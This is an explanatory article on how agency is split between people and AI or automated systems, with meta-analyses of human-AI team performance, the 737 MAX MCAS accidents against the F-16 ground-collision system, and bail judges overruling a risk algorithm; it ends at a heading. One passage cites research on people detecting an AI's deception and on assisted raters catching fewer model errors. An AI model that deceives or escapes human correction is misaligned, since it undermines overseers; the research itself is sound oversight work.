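# Human and AI agency in collaboration, and how the split affects results

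## What agency means, and how joint results are measured

Human–AI collaboration is work in which a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system contribute to the same task, such as flying an aircraft, reading an X-ray or writing an advertisement. In every collaboration, something determines which partner starts an action, which one assigns the work and whose decision stands when they disagree. This may be a statute, a job description or the layout of a screen. Researchers discuss this division as agency. They judge its results by comparing the pair with the person working alone, the AI working alone, or whichever of the two does better. The choice matters because the same experiment can count as a success on one comparison and a failure on another.

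### Agency, control and authority

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, describes LookOut, an experimental assistant for the email and calendar program Outlook. Suppose a colleague's message suggests lunch next week, and the reader means to finish the message before doing anything else. Meanwhile, LookOut analyses the text, estimates how likely the reader is to want to schedule something and, if the estimate is high enough, opens the calendar and fills in a draft appointment. Reading on and scheduling are both reasonable next steps, but they need the same screen.

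Agency means starting and directing action toward a goal. If LookOut opens the calendar unprompted, the software has agency in the scheduling; if the reader clicks the LookOut icon, the reader has it. Control is the means by which either partner carries out an intention. LookOut's controls are the icon, the editable fields of the draft, and a spoken "yes" or "go away". Authority is the right to decide what happens when the partners disagree. The reader keeps it throughout, because they decide whether to save the draft and can dismiss the assistant with a word. Software can therefore have a good deal of agency without authority, and a person with full authority can exercise little agency, for instance by approving a long series of actions that an AI system proposed.

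In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) review 134 papers on creative work with AI. They make the same distinction between agency and control, and note that the literature often blurs it. They treat authority as part of how a system distributes agency, but it deserves a separate term because a partner may start most of the actions and still lose every dispute.

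Saying that a machine has agency does not imply that it is conscious. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) defines agency as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and grades it along seven dimensions: representing the environment, pursuing goals, forming expectations, choosing among actions, planning, learning from outcomes, and doing all of this without outside intervention. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has a small degree of agency by this measure. People still set most of the goals of today's AI agents, and the agents are free to choose the steps in between, as when a passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination. Chai and Railton see a drawback to this freedom, because a car that must brake within a split second cannot consult anyone first.

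### From fixed lists to shared initiative

Attempts to divide work between people and machines on principle date from the middle of the twentieth century. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) advised the United States board developing new air traffic equipment on what people should do and what machines should do. They judged people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns under changing conditions, improvising, drawing on relevant experience and reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. They judged machines faster and stronger, and better at routine work, computation, short-term storage and carrying on several activities at once.

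The group also argued against the common idea that people should monitor automatic equipment, because their attention lapses during long periods of inactivity. In general, they wrote, "machines should monitor humans". They added that nobody could foresee what engineers would later build, and several entries in their list have since become outdated.

Nine years later, Licklider (1960) proposed a closer partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. Licklider had found, from a self-kept record of working hours, that about 85% of "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching, calculating and plotting graphs. Computers could take over that part, while people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses and evaluate the results. Licklider expected the partnership to perform intellectual work far more effectively than a person alone, but made no comparison with a computer alone,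 which was hardly a rival in 1960. Licklider conceded that machines might eventually pull ahead, and that the period of partnership before then could last 10 years or 500.

Both schemes assign functions in advance. Horvitz's contribution to what researchers call mixed-initiative interaction was a way to let the assignment change from one moment to the next. LookOut has three options when a message opens: do nothing, ask the reader, or act. Let *p* be the estimated probability that the reader wants to schedule something. The expected utility of acting is then

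*p* × (value of acting when the reader wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when the reader does not),

and the other two options have matching expressions. The software takes the option with the highest total. Suppose, for illustration, that opening the calendar is worth 1 when the reader wants it and 0.4 when not, that silence is worth 0.5 when the reader wanted help and 1 when not, and that a question is worth 0.8 either way. LookOut should then stay silent while *p* is below 0.40, ask between 0.40 and about 0.67, and open the calendar above that. If the reader is deep in other work, an unwanted calendar does more harm; at a value of 0.1 the threshold for acting rises to about 0.78. Horvitz let users set these values, or the thresholds themselves, so that the person kept authority even over the rule that handed out the agency.

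### The Human Agency Scale

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Human Agency Scale for computer work in general. The scale describes how much human involvement a task requires when an AI agent works on it. An AI agent is a program that plans its own steps and uses software tools on someone's behalf.

| Level | The person's part in the task | Approach it suits |
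|---|---|---|
| H1 | None; the agent handles the whole task | Automation |
| H2 | Minimal input, which the agent needs for its best performance | Automation |
| H3 | Equal partnership, which outperforms either partner alone | Collaboration |
| H4 | Input without which the agent cannot complete the task | Collaboration |
| H5 | Continuous involvement, without which the agent cannot function | Collaboration |

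The Human Agency Scale is based on what the person must contribute, unlike engineers' standard levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, which are based on what the machine can do. Different tasks suit different levels of the Human Agency Scale, so a higher level is not inherently better.

Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues collected ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations, and had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted H3. Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9% of tasks, and for 47.5% the workers wanted more human agency than the experts thought necessary. In 16 occupations, including computer programming, the experts mostly chose H1.

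These are opinions about tasks, and they predate much of the recent progress in AI agents. The definition of H3 includes the claim that the partnership outperforms either partner, but the questionnaire described H3 to workers only as "moderate collaboration needed". Workers who chose it were therefore judging how much collaboration a task needs, not whether the partnership would perform better. The scale also doesn't specify who has authority over the result. An agent at H1 may do the whole task and still hand its result to a manager who can reject it. Other researchers have since applied the scale to records of real conversations with AI systems, which comes closer to observed behaviour.

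### Augmentation, synergy and joint-process gain

A claim that a human and an AI perform better together needs a baseline. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two. It calls the result human augmentation if the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy if the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

Suppose a person working alone answers 70% of a set of questions correctly, an AI system answers 80% correctly, and the person reaches 76% after seeing the AI's answers. The pair scores six points higher than the person alone, which is human augmentation. It scores four points lower than the AI alone, so there is no synergy, and anyone who cared only about accuracy would have done better to use the AI's answers unchanged. From here on, "augmented" means only that the pair outperformed the person alone,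 not that the AI merely took part or that the person learned something from it.

The right baseline depends on the available options. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the realistic alternative to a team is the person working alone, so augmentation is the relevant measure. Elsewhere, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, most people who praise human–AI teams assume that the team outperforms both the person and the AI working alone, because otherwise one would use the better of the two.

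Suppose a person and an AI answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 56 questions, only the AI on 24, only the person on 14, and neither on 6. If the person keeps every answer on which the two agree, the result depends on the 38 disagreements. They would score 76 together if the person accepted 12 of the 24 answers that only the AI had right and kept 8 of the 14 that only the person had right. The person would then have corrected 8 of the AI's errors but rejected 12 of its right answers, leaving the joint score four points below the AI's own score of 80. When the AI is the stronger partner, synergy requires more corrections than rejections of right answers.

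In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive general conditions of this kind and conclude that synergy depends on either partner's ability to identify and correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they also found what they call a dominance trap, in which a strong AI advantage can weaken the human correction that synergy depends on. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because partners often work from the same evidence. A formal model of combined judgement in radiology accounts for this overlap.

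A person who chose correctly in every disagreement would bring the pair's score to 94. No rule for choosing between the partners' ready answers could solve the remaining six questions, because both partners got them wrong. If the pair solves some of them after an exchange, the exchange has produced correct answers that neither partner had. This is the clearest form of joint-process gain, which is improvement that comes from the interaction itself rather than from adopting the partner's ready answer. Augmentation can occur without joint-process gain. A person who copies the AI's better answer fully meets the definition of augmentation, even though the exchange has added nothing that the AI did not already have.

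In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,886 questions on knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception to human volunteers and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. A rule that chose between the human and AI answers based on stated confidence scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The possible gain was small because people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were.

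On the questions where the model was least sure, volunteers then saw its two most likely answers with brief explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with the AI's 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test set. Most of the improvement came from volunteers adopting the AI's correct suggestions. They gained 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

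A larger study found a greater potential gain from combining human and AI judgments, but achieving it was similarly difficult. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) covers 3,957 items from safety-relevant tasks. On 12.7% of them, committees of unassisted people were right and the AI was wrong. Using the committees' answers on those items and the AI's on the rest would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%. No method the researchers tried captured this gain consistently, and raters who received AI assistance corrected fewer of the model's errors.

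### The pooled evidence

Results vary widely between experiments, so estimating how human–AI pairs usually perform calls for a meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have carried out two. The first drew on experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI systems that classify or predict. The second (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers generative AI and draws on an almost entirely different set of studies. Both report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

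| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 places the average person with AI at about the 70th percentile of people without it, which is a substantial gain. On average, then, people in these experiments were augmented, but the pairs did not reach synergy. Someone who knew in advance which partner was stronger would have scored higher by using that partner alone. The pattern recurred in new studies with newer technology, so it is hard to dismiss as an accident of the first sample. The fall from −0.23 to −0.35 does not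 show that collaboration has become worse, because the two intervals overlap and the experiments differ.

The negative figure for generative AI also comes from a small share of the data. The 2024 analysis included only papers that tested the person, the AI and the pair. The 2026 analysis required tests of only the person and the pair, and fewer than one in ten of its effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone. These 171 effect sizes come from 54 experiments, which may differ systematically from the rest. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the estimate shrank to −0.20, still clearly below zero. The gain over people alone may be overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

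Neither average predicts much about a particular workplace, because in both analyses more than 90% of the variation among effect sizes reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise. Pooling also puts speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale, although a hospital and an advertising agency would not treat them as interchangeable.

The age of the systems also matters. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) observe in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the 2024 figures come from studies that often used simple classifiers, so they may not describe collaboration with current systems. The newer analysis covers more recent systems but still lags behind current ones, because it accepts only peer-reviewed papers in English and models improve during peer review.

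Its method is also unusual in that AI agents did the searching, screening, reading and extraction. They narrowed 15,495 records to the 420 papers, and the system repeats the process as new studies appear. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. An auditing agent built on another developer's model also re-examined 30 per stage. It agreed with 90% of abstract decisions and 83% of full-text decisions, and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size among the extracted figures. That is encouraging, but finding no such errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in as many as one paper in ten.

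### What went with better results

In the 2024 analysis, the partners' relative strength most sharply distinguished gains from losses. When people alone outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either (g = +0.46). When the AI alone was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that produced both outcomes with the same interface and participant pool, and an AI that was 73% accurate in both tasks. People alone scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the pair scored 69%, below the AI. People alone scored 81% at classifying birds, and the pair scored 90%, above both.

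Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they pooled, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the result depended on this judgement. The explanation fits the figures but remains a hypothesis, and the review and bird tasks differ in more than the participants' skill.

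Relative strength has the opposite effect on augmentation. In both analyses, people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI was the stronger partner, presumably because a better adviser gives more correct answers. An organisation that measures only augmentation will therefore see its largest improvements where a person's participation may be reducing accuracy.

The type of task mattered too. In the 2024 results, pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27 on decision tasks, in which people choose among fixed options, and better by 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing text or making images. The difference between the two types was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was estimated from 34 effect sizes, and its interval (−0.09 to 0.48) included zero. Creation may suit pairs because it combines a part that needs insight with routine work that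 the AI can take over. In the 2026 results, however, the AI's lead over people was concentrated in decision tasks, so the apparent effect of task type may partly reflect which partner was stronger.

In most decision experiments, both partners answer the whole question. Others divide the labour, giving each partner a different part. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis set this division in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. By 2026 there were more, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that division of labour was associated with both higher augmentation and higher synergy.

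This is a correlation. Nobody randomly assigned experiments to divided or undivided work, and researchers who split a task have probably chosen one that splits cleanly, which could by itself raise the pair's score. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested each characteristic separately without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat the differences as descriptive. Results from Xu and colleagues give some support for this caution. When they broke questions into parts and sent people the parts on which the AI was unsure, accuracy rose by 10 to 25 points on three sets of questions but did not rise on detecting deception, presumably because the parts covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

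The evidence on explanations from the AI is more mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 results but were associated with higher augmentation in the 2026 results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) suggests that explanations may have helped little in the older studies because participants were rarely told the correct answer after each case, and so could not learn which explanations to trust. Its review of all 74 papers found only 10 studies that gave this feedback. Explanations without feedback were associated with a loss of 0.31 relative to the better partner, and explanations with feedback with a gain of 0.30, although the interval around that gain includes zero and the estimate is based on only 24 effect sizes.

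None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so this too is an association, and feedback may have accompanied easier or better-designed tasks. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on who had been right. Participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable, which they needed to know to correct its errors.

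## Aircraft in which pilot and computer can both move the controls

In some aircraft, a pilot and a computer can both move the same control surface, so they can give it opposite commands within seconds of each other. To override the computer, the pilot has to reverse something the aircraft is already doing, whereas a judge who overrules a recommendation can simply set it aside. On two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts, and 346 people died. By contrast, the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls from the pilot to prevent a crash, and the US Air Force credits it with saving 12 pilots.

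Both systems are conventional automation rather than learned AI, so they follow rules that engineers wrote. They belong here because the split of agency between pilot and computer is unusually easy to see. Each system can start an action by itself, and for MCAS, a flight recorder logged what the pilots and the computer did, second by second.

### How MCAS worked

A 737 pilot can raise or lower the nose in two ways. Pulling or pushing the control column moves the elevators, two hinged panels at the tail. Switches on the column drive a motor that tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing that carries the elevators. Pilots call this trimming and use it to relieve the force they would otherwise have to hold on the column. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, pulling on the column cannot make up for it.

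The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020), these engines made the column feel lighter near a stall than the regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with MCAS, software that worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) rose above a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down, and the column felt heavier. It moved the stabiliser by 0.27° a second and by up to 2.5° at low speed, so a full command took a little over nine seconds.

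Indonesia's accident investigators set out the original logic in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019):

1. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but on any one flight MCAS used only one of them.
2. When that sensor gave a high reading, MCAS trimmed the nose down.
3. If a pilot pressed the trim switch, MCAS stopped, and the pilot could reverse what it had done.
4. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset. If the reading was still high five seconds later, it issued a new command, starting from wherever the stabiliser then was.

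A pilot who trimmed only partway back therefore ended each cycle with the nose trimmed lower than before. The stabiliser could move at most 4.2° nose-down, so two full commands without correction were enough to reach the limit. Brief corrections could do harm, because each one reset MCAS. KNKT lists three ways to end the cycle: leaving the trim switches alone, trimming all the way back every time, or cutting power to the motor with the two cutout switches.

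On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted nose-down trim. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active. The cutout switches removed all power from the trim motor, so a crew could shut MCAS out only by giving up its own electric trim and turning a wheel by hand. The pilots had authority over the stabiliser throughout, but an override with the trim switches could expire after five seconds.

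### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor read about 21° higher than the one on the right, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta, and MCAS began trimming the nose down. It activated 12 times over 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the crew used the cutout switches. They then trimmed with the hand wheel and landed safely.

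The next morning a new crew took off from Jakarta as flight 610. The stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, started as the nose lifted and ran for most of the flight. The captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. About two minutes after take-off the crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain then called for the flaps to be extended again. This disabled MCAS, which cannot work with the flaps out, but nobody had told the crew that. When the flaps came back up, nearly five minutes into the flight, MCAS started trimming the nose down again.

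Over the next five minutes MCAS activated 21 times, and the captain trimmed the nose back up after each activation. KNKT's timings add up to roughly 95 seconds of nose-down trim from MCAS and 120 seconds of nose-up trim from the pilots. The pilots' trim took longer partly because, with the flaps retracted, their switches moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. Meanwhile, the first officer was working through a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which did not address the stabiliser.

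Ten minutes after take-off, the captain handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. KNKT could not establish why. The captain may have been unaware of the need for it, too busy to explain, or confident that the first officer would notice.

| Time after handover | MCAS nose-down command | First officer's nose-up trim in response | Lowest trim reading (0 is fully nose-down) | Pull on the column |
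|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | – |
| 21 seconds | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 33 seconds | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 49 seconds | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |

The captain had mostly brought the reading back above 5. In these four cycles, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for 10. He resisted mainly by pulling on the column, with a force that peaked at 103 pounds (about 47 kg), but the column could no longer compensate for the stabiliser. A fifth MCAS command had just begun when the recording stopped, one minute after the handover. All 189 people on board died.

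### What Boeing expected of the crew

Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual and the training for pilots moving from the older 737. The FAA agreed to this after Boeing argued in 2016 that MCAS ran in the background, that crews would not encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures covered any failure.

An alert that the two sensors disagreed might also have helped. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and decided the fix could wait for an update planned for 2020.

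The use of a single sensor also depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. In line with FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that a crew would respond to an unwanted activation within three seconds and then trim the aircraft fully back. It therefore classed such an activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous". According to KNKT, a major failure may have a probability of up to one in 100,000, whereas a system whose failure would be hazardous needs sensors with less than a one in 10 million chance of failing. KNKT put the actual rate on the MAX at about one sensor failure per million flight hours. That estimate is rough, because it comes from one failure in a young fleet, but it falls between the two limits, so a single sensor was acceptable only if pilots responded as Boeing expected.

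Boeing had only partly tested the assumption. Its simulator trials covered a 0.6° activation, the limit in the original design, but not the 2.5° it later allowed at low speed. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to trim each one out. On flight 610, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation but used the trim switch only after MCAS had run for its full ten seconds. KNKT considers this delay understandable because the crew were reacting to a heavy column without knowing the cause.

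The FAA drew a more favourable conclusion from the previous evening's flight, that an average crew with no prior awareness could identify and handle the failure. That was a lot to infer from one crew, and the captain of that flight had some preparation. Before departure, the engineer in Denpasar had explained the aircraft's recent faults and the new sensor, and KNKT believes this helped the captain identify the problem. As far as the voice recorder shows, no one on flight 610 discussed the previous faults before take-off.

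### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring pilots to follow a revised runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes the cutout switches, if the stabiliser moved without a command from the crew. Boeing also told airlines about MCAS, but left the software unchanged while it worked on a correction.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the Ethiopian investigators found that faulty data from a broken angle-of-attack sensor set off a series of cockpit warnings and then MCAS, which repeatedly pointed the nose down. This crew did use the cutout switches, but they could not trim by hand, and the electric motor had power again when MCAS issued its last command. The FAA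 later required Boeing to analyse and test the force needed to turn the hand wheel, out of concern that this force had played a part in the accidents.

The investigators disagreed about how much responsibility to assign to the crew and the airline. The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB (2022), took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after the Ethiopian report left them out. It accepted that the unwanted MCAS commands were a cause. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB wanted the probable cause to also include the crew's failure to use electric trim adequately and manage engine thrust properly, and proposed the airline's failure to prepare its crews as a contributing factor. In further comments, the NTSB said the sensor gave a faulty reading because an impact, most likely with a bird, had torn off its vane.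 It also called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every operator four months before the crash.

Both accounts can be true. The airline had received the information, and the crew still lost control. Informing an airline does not give its pilots practice in a simulator, and neither the information nor the practice changes how quickly the stabiliser moves.

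### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. Boeing could not remove MCAS, because without it the aircraft does not meet the rules on how the column must feel. Instead, Boeing changed the software in three main ways before the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

First, MCAS now compares the two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5°. The sensors on flight 610 differed by 21°, so this check would have prevented every activation on that flight. Second, MCAS can issue only one command each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. If a pilot trims during the command, MCAS pauses. It may resume after the pilot releases the switch, but only to complete the original command. Third, MCAS stops before the stabiliser reaches a position that the pilots could not counter with the elevators. Boeing says the control column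 can always override MCAS within this limit.

These changes let the pilots keep control even if they never find the cutout switches, because the computer can now move the stabiliser only a limited amount. Under the original logic, the pilots had to correct every new command for as long as the false reading lasted. The FAA required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure, whereas the original safety assessment had assumed a quick response. The sensor-disagreement alert became standard, and pilots now have to complete special training on the MAX, but the new software has to be safe even if that training fails.

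### The F-16's ground collision system

The computer has much greater power over the flight path in the F-16. Auto GCAS continuously projects the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the projection shows that the aircraft is about to run out of room to avoid the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot. It acts without waiting for the pilot's approval because the pilot may be unable to respond. Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain and make them pass out, and a disoriented pilot may fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground without realising it.

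The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid impeding the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force responsible for its fighters, explains that the system should activate only when a ground collision would otherwise happen. Ranking collision prevention last makes sense because a pilot who flies low on purpose would soon stop trusting software that kept pulling the aircraft up, and an unwanted climb can be dangerous in combat. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override the system, so the system can start a recovery on its own, but the pilot has final authority over it.

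The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes into the ground or sea in the last two months of that year, when installation was just starting, and the system saved two others within four months of its introduction. Edwards AFB describes a later case in which a trainee from an allied country lost consciousness under high acceleration and survived because the system flew the aircraft away from the ground.

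The highest official count of saves, from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The laboratory, which developed the system, also estimates that crashes of this type account for 75% of F-16 deaths and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of them. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths. However, the 98% is an estimate of what the system can do, and the counts of saves leave out any recoveries that were unnecessary or came too late.

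These saves are examples of human augmentation, since the pilot alone would probably have died. They provide little evidence about synergy, because Auto GCAS cannot fly the rest of the mission, so there is no computer-only result to compare them with.

### Why the outcomes differed

Both systems could move the aircraft against the pilot's commands, so this ability alone cannot explain why one killed people and the other saved them. Their designs differed in several ways.

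| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High reading from one sensor | High reading, with two sensors in agreement | Projected collision with the ground |
| Duration | Up to 2.5° at a time, with repeats while the reading stayed high | One command of at most 2.5° | One recovery, until the aircraft is clear of the ground |
| Pilot's means of stopping it | Trim switches, temporarily; cutout switches, permanently | The same switches; the column alone can also keep control | Override function |

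A false angle-of-attack reading started both 737 conflicts, and MCAS responded to it as programmed. The same sensor, with the same error, was on the aircraft that landed safely in Jakarta the evening before flight 610. The false reading therefore explains why pilot and computer came into conflict, but not why only one of the two crews landed safely.

Repetition explains more of the difference. On flight 610 the captain countered 21 activations, but the first officer corrected too little for four, and the aircraft was lost. Either pilot could still have flown the aircraft after a single command of the same size. The limit on repeated commands therefore matters even with two sensors, because it would protect the crew if both sensors were wrong in the same way.

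The systems also intervene at different moments. Auto GCAS waits until a crash is almost certain, when not acting would usually mean death, so Horvitz's expected-utility rule would clearly favour acting. Many of the pilots it rescues are unconscious or disoriented, so they give no useful opposing command. MCAS acted against pilots who were awake and pulling the other way. Their persistent opposition was a sign that the sensor reading might be false, but the original logic responded to it only by resetting and starting again.

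The effect of the pilots' knowledge is harder to judge. Comparing the two Lion Air crews suggests that it helped, because only the captain who had heard about the new sensor found the cutout switches. But the crews may also have differed in skill, and KNKT notes earlier weaknesses in the flight 610 first officer's aircraft handling. In the Ethiopian crash, the pilots knew about the cutout switches and used them, but this was not enough. The F-16 trainee was unconscious at the moment of rescue, so knowledge played no part. Knowledge matters most where a design relies on the pilot to correct the computer. The original MCAS relied on pilots in this way, but they were not given the information they needed.

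## Judges and other people who may overrule an algorithm

In many American courts, an algorithm estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judge makes the decision and can overrule the algorithm for any reason, without the physical effort that pilots needed to counter MCAS. Supporters of this arrangement expect judges to catch the algorithm's mistakes, but in the city where economists have tested this most directly, about nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone.

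### One city's bail court

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for characteristics such as age, past convictions, pending charges and probation status, and turns the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest. It recommends detention for defendants with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

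The judge reads the scores in a report that also contains information the algorithm does not use, including the details of the charge, the defendant's race and address, and any warnings from a pretrial services officer. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasts less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail, and the judge typically asks no questions.

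By law, these judges should release most defendants while keeping missed court dates and new arrests to a minimum, and they may not use detention as punishment. Judge and algorithm therefore have the same measurable aim, which is rare in court decisions. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The algorithm still influenced their decisions, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switches to detention.

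### The outcomes nobody sees

Evaluating an override requires knowing what would have happened without it. If a judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained, court records show whether that person returned to court, but if a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody can find out whether that person would have returned. This is known as the selective-labels problem, because outcomes are available only for the people judges release.

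Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. The algorithm would also have released 80 people, including 70 whom the judge released, of whom 10 committed misconduct, and 10 whom the judge detained. Its misconduct rate would be between 12.5%, if all of those last 10 would have behaved, and 25%, if none would have. The judge's rate falls within that range, so we can't tell from these records which did better. The city's records don't show how detained defendants would have behaved either, and depending on what one assumes about them, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

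Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's rota. Which judge a defendant gets within a given shift is close to random, so judges see similar defendants but release different shares of them, from just over 70% to more than 95%. The estimate has four steps:

1. Choose a risk score as a cutoff and take all defendants at or below it.
2. For each judge, calculate what share of these defendants the judge released, and what share of those released committed misconduct.
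3. Draw a straight line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The line then gives the expected misconduct rate if the court released everyone below the cutoff, which is what the algorithm would do.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, and compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The last step separates skill from leniency, so a judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends but ranks them by risk in the same way counts as equally skilled.

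### Nine judges in ten

After allowing for sampling error, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm would have had. On average, the judges' rate was 2.4 percentage points higher, or about 15%. Automatic decisions at the same release rates would have prevented roughly 300 incidents of misconduct a year. The 90% figure also appears in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

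The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides, so a judge in that group may have made many good overrides that the bad ones outweighed. The estimate is fairly robust. It was 91% when the economists weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and at least 87% when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and put limits on the rest.

According to the same analysis, 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges. The estimate also depends more on the straight line, because it requires a misconduct rate for all defendants, including those whom most judges detain.

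All the judges in the study saw the algorithm's scores, so the study cannot show whether the algorithm augmented them. There was no synergy for 90% of the judges, because they did not outperform the algorithm alone. The other 10% did outperform it, but they may not have reached synergy either, because the study did not measure how well they would have done without the scores.

### What the better judges did differently

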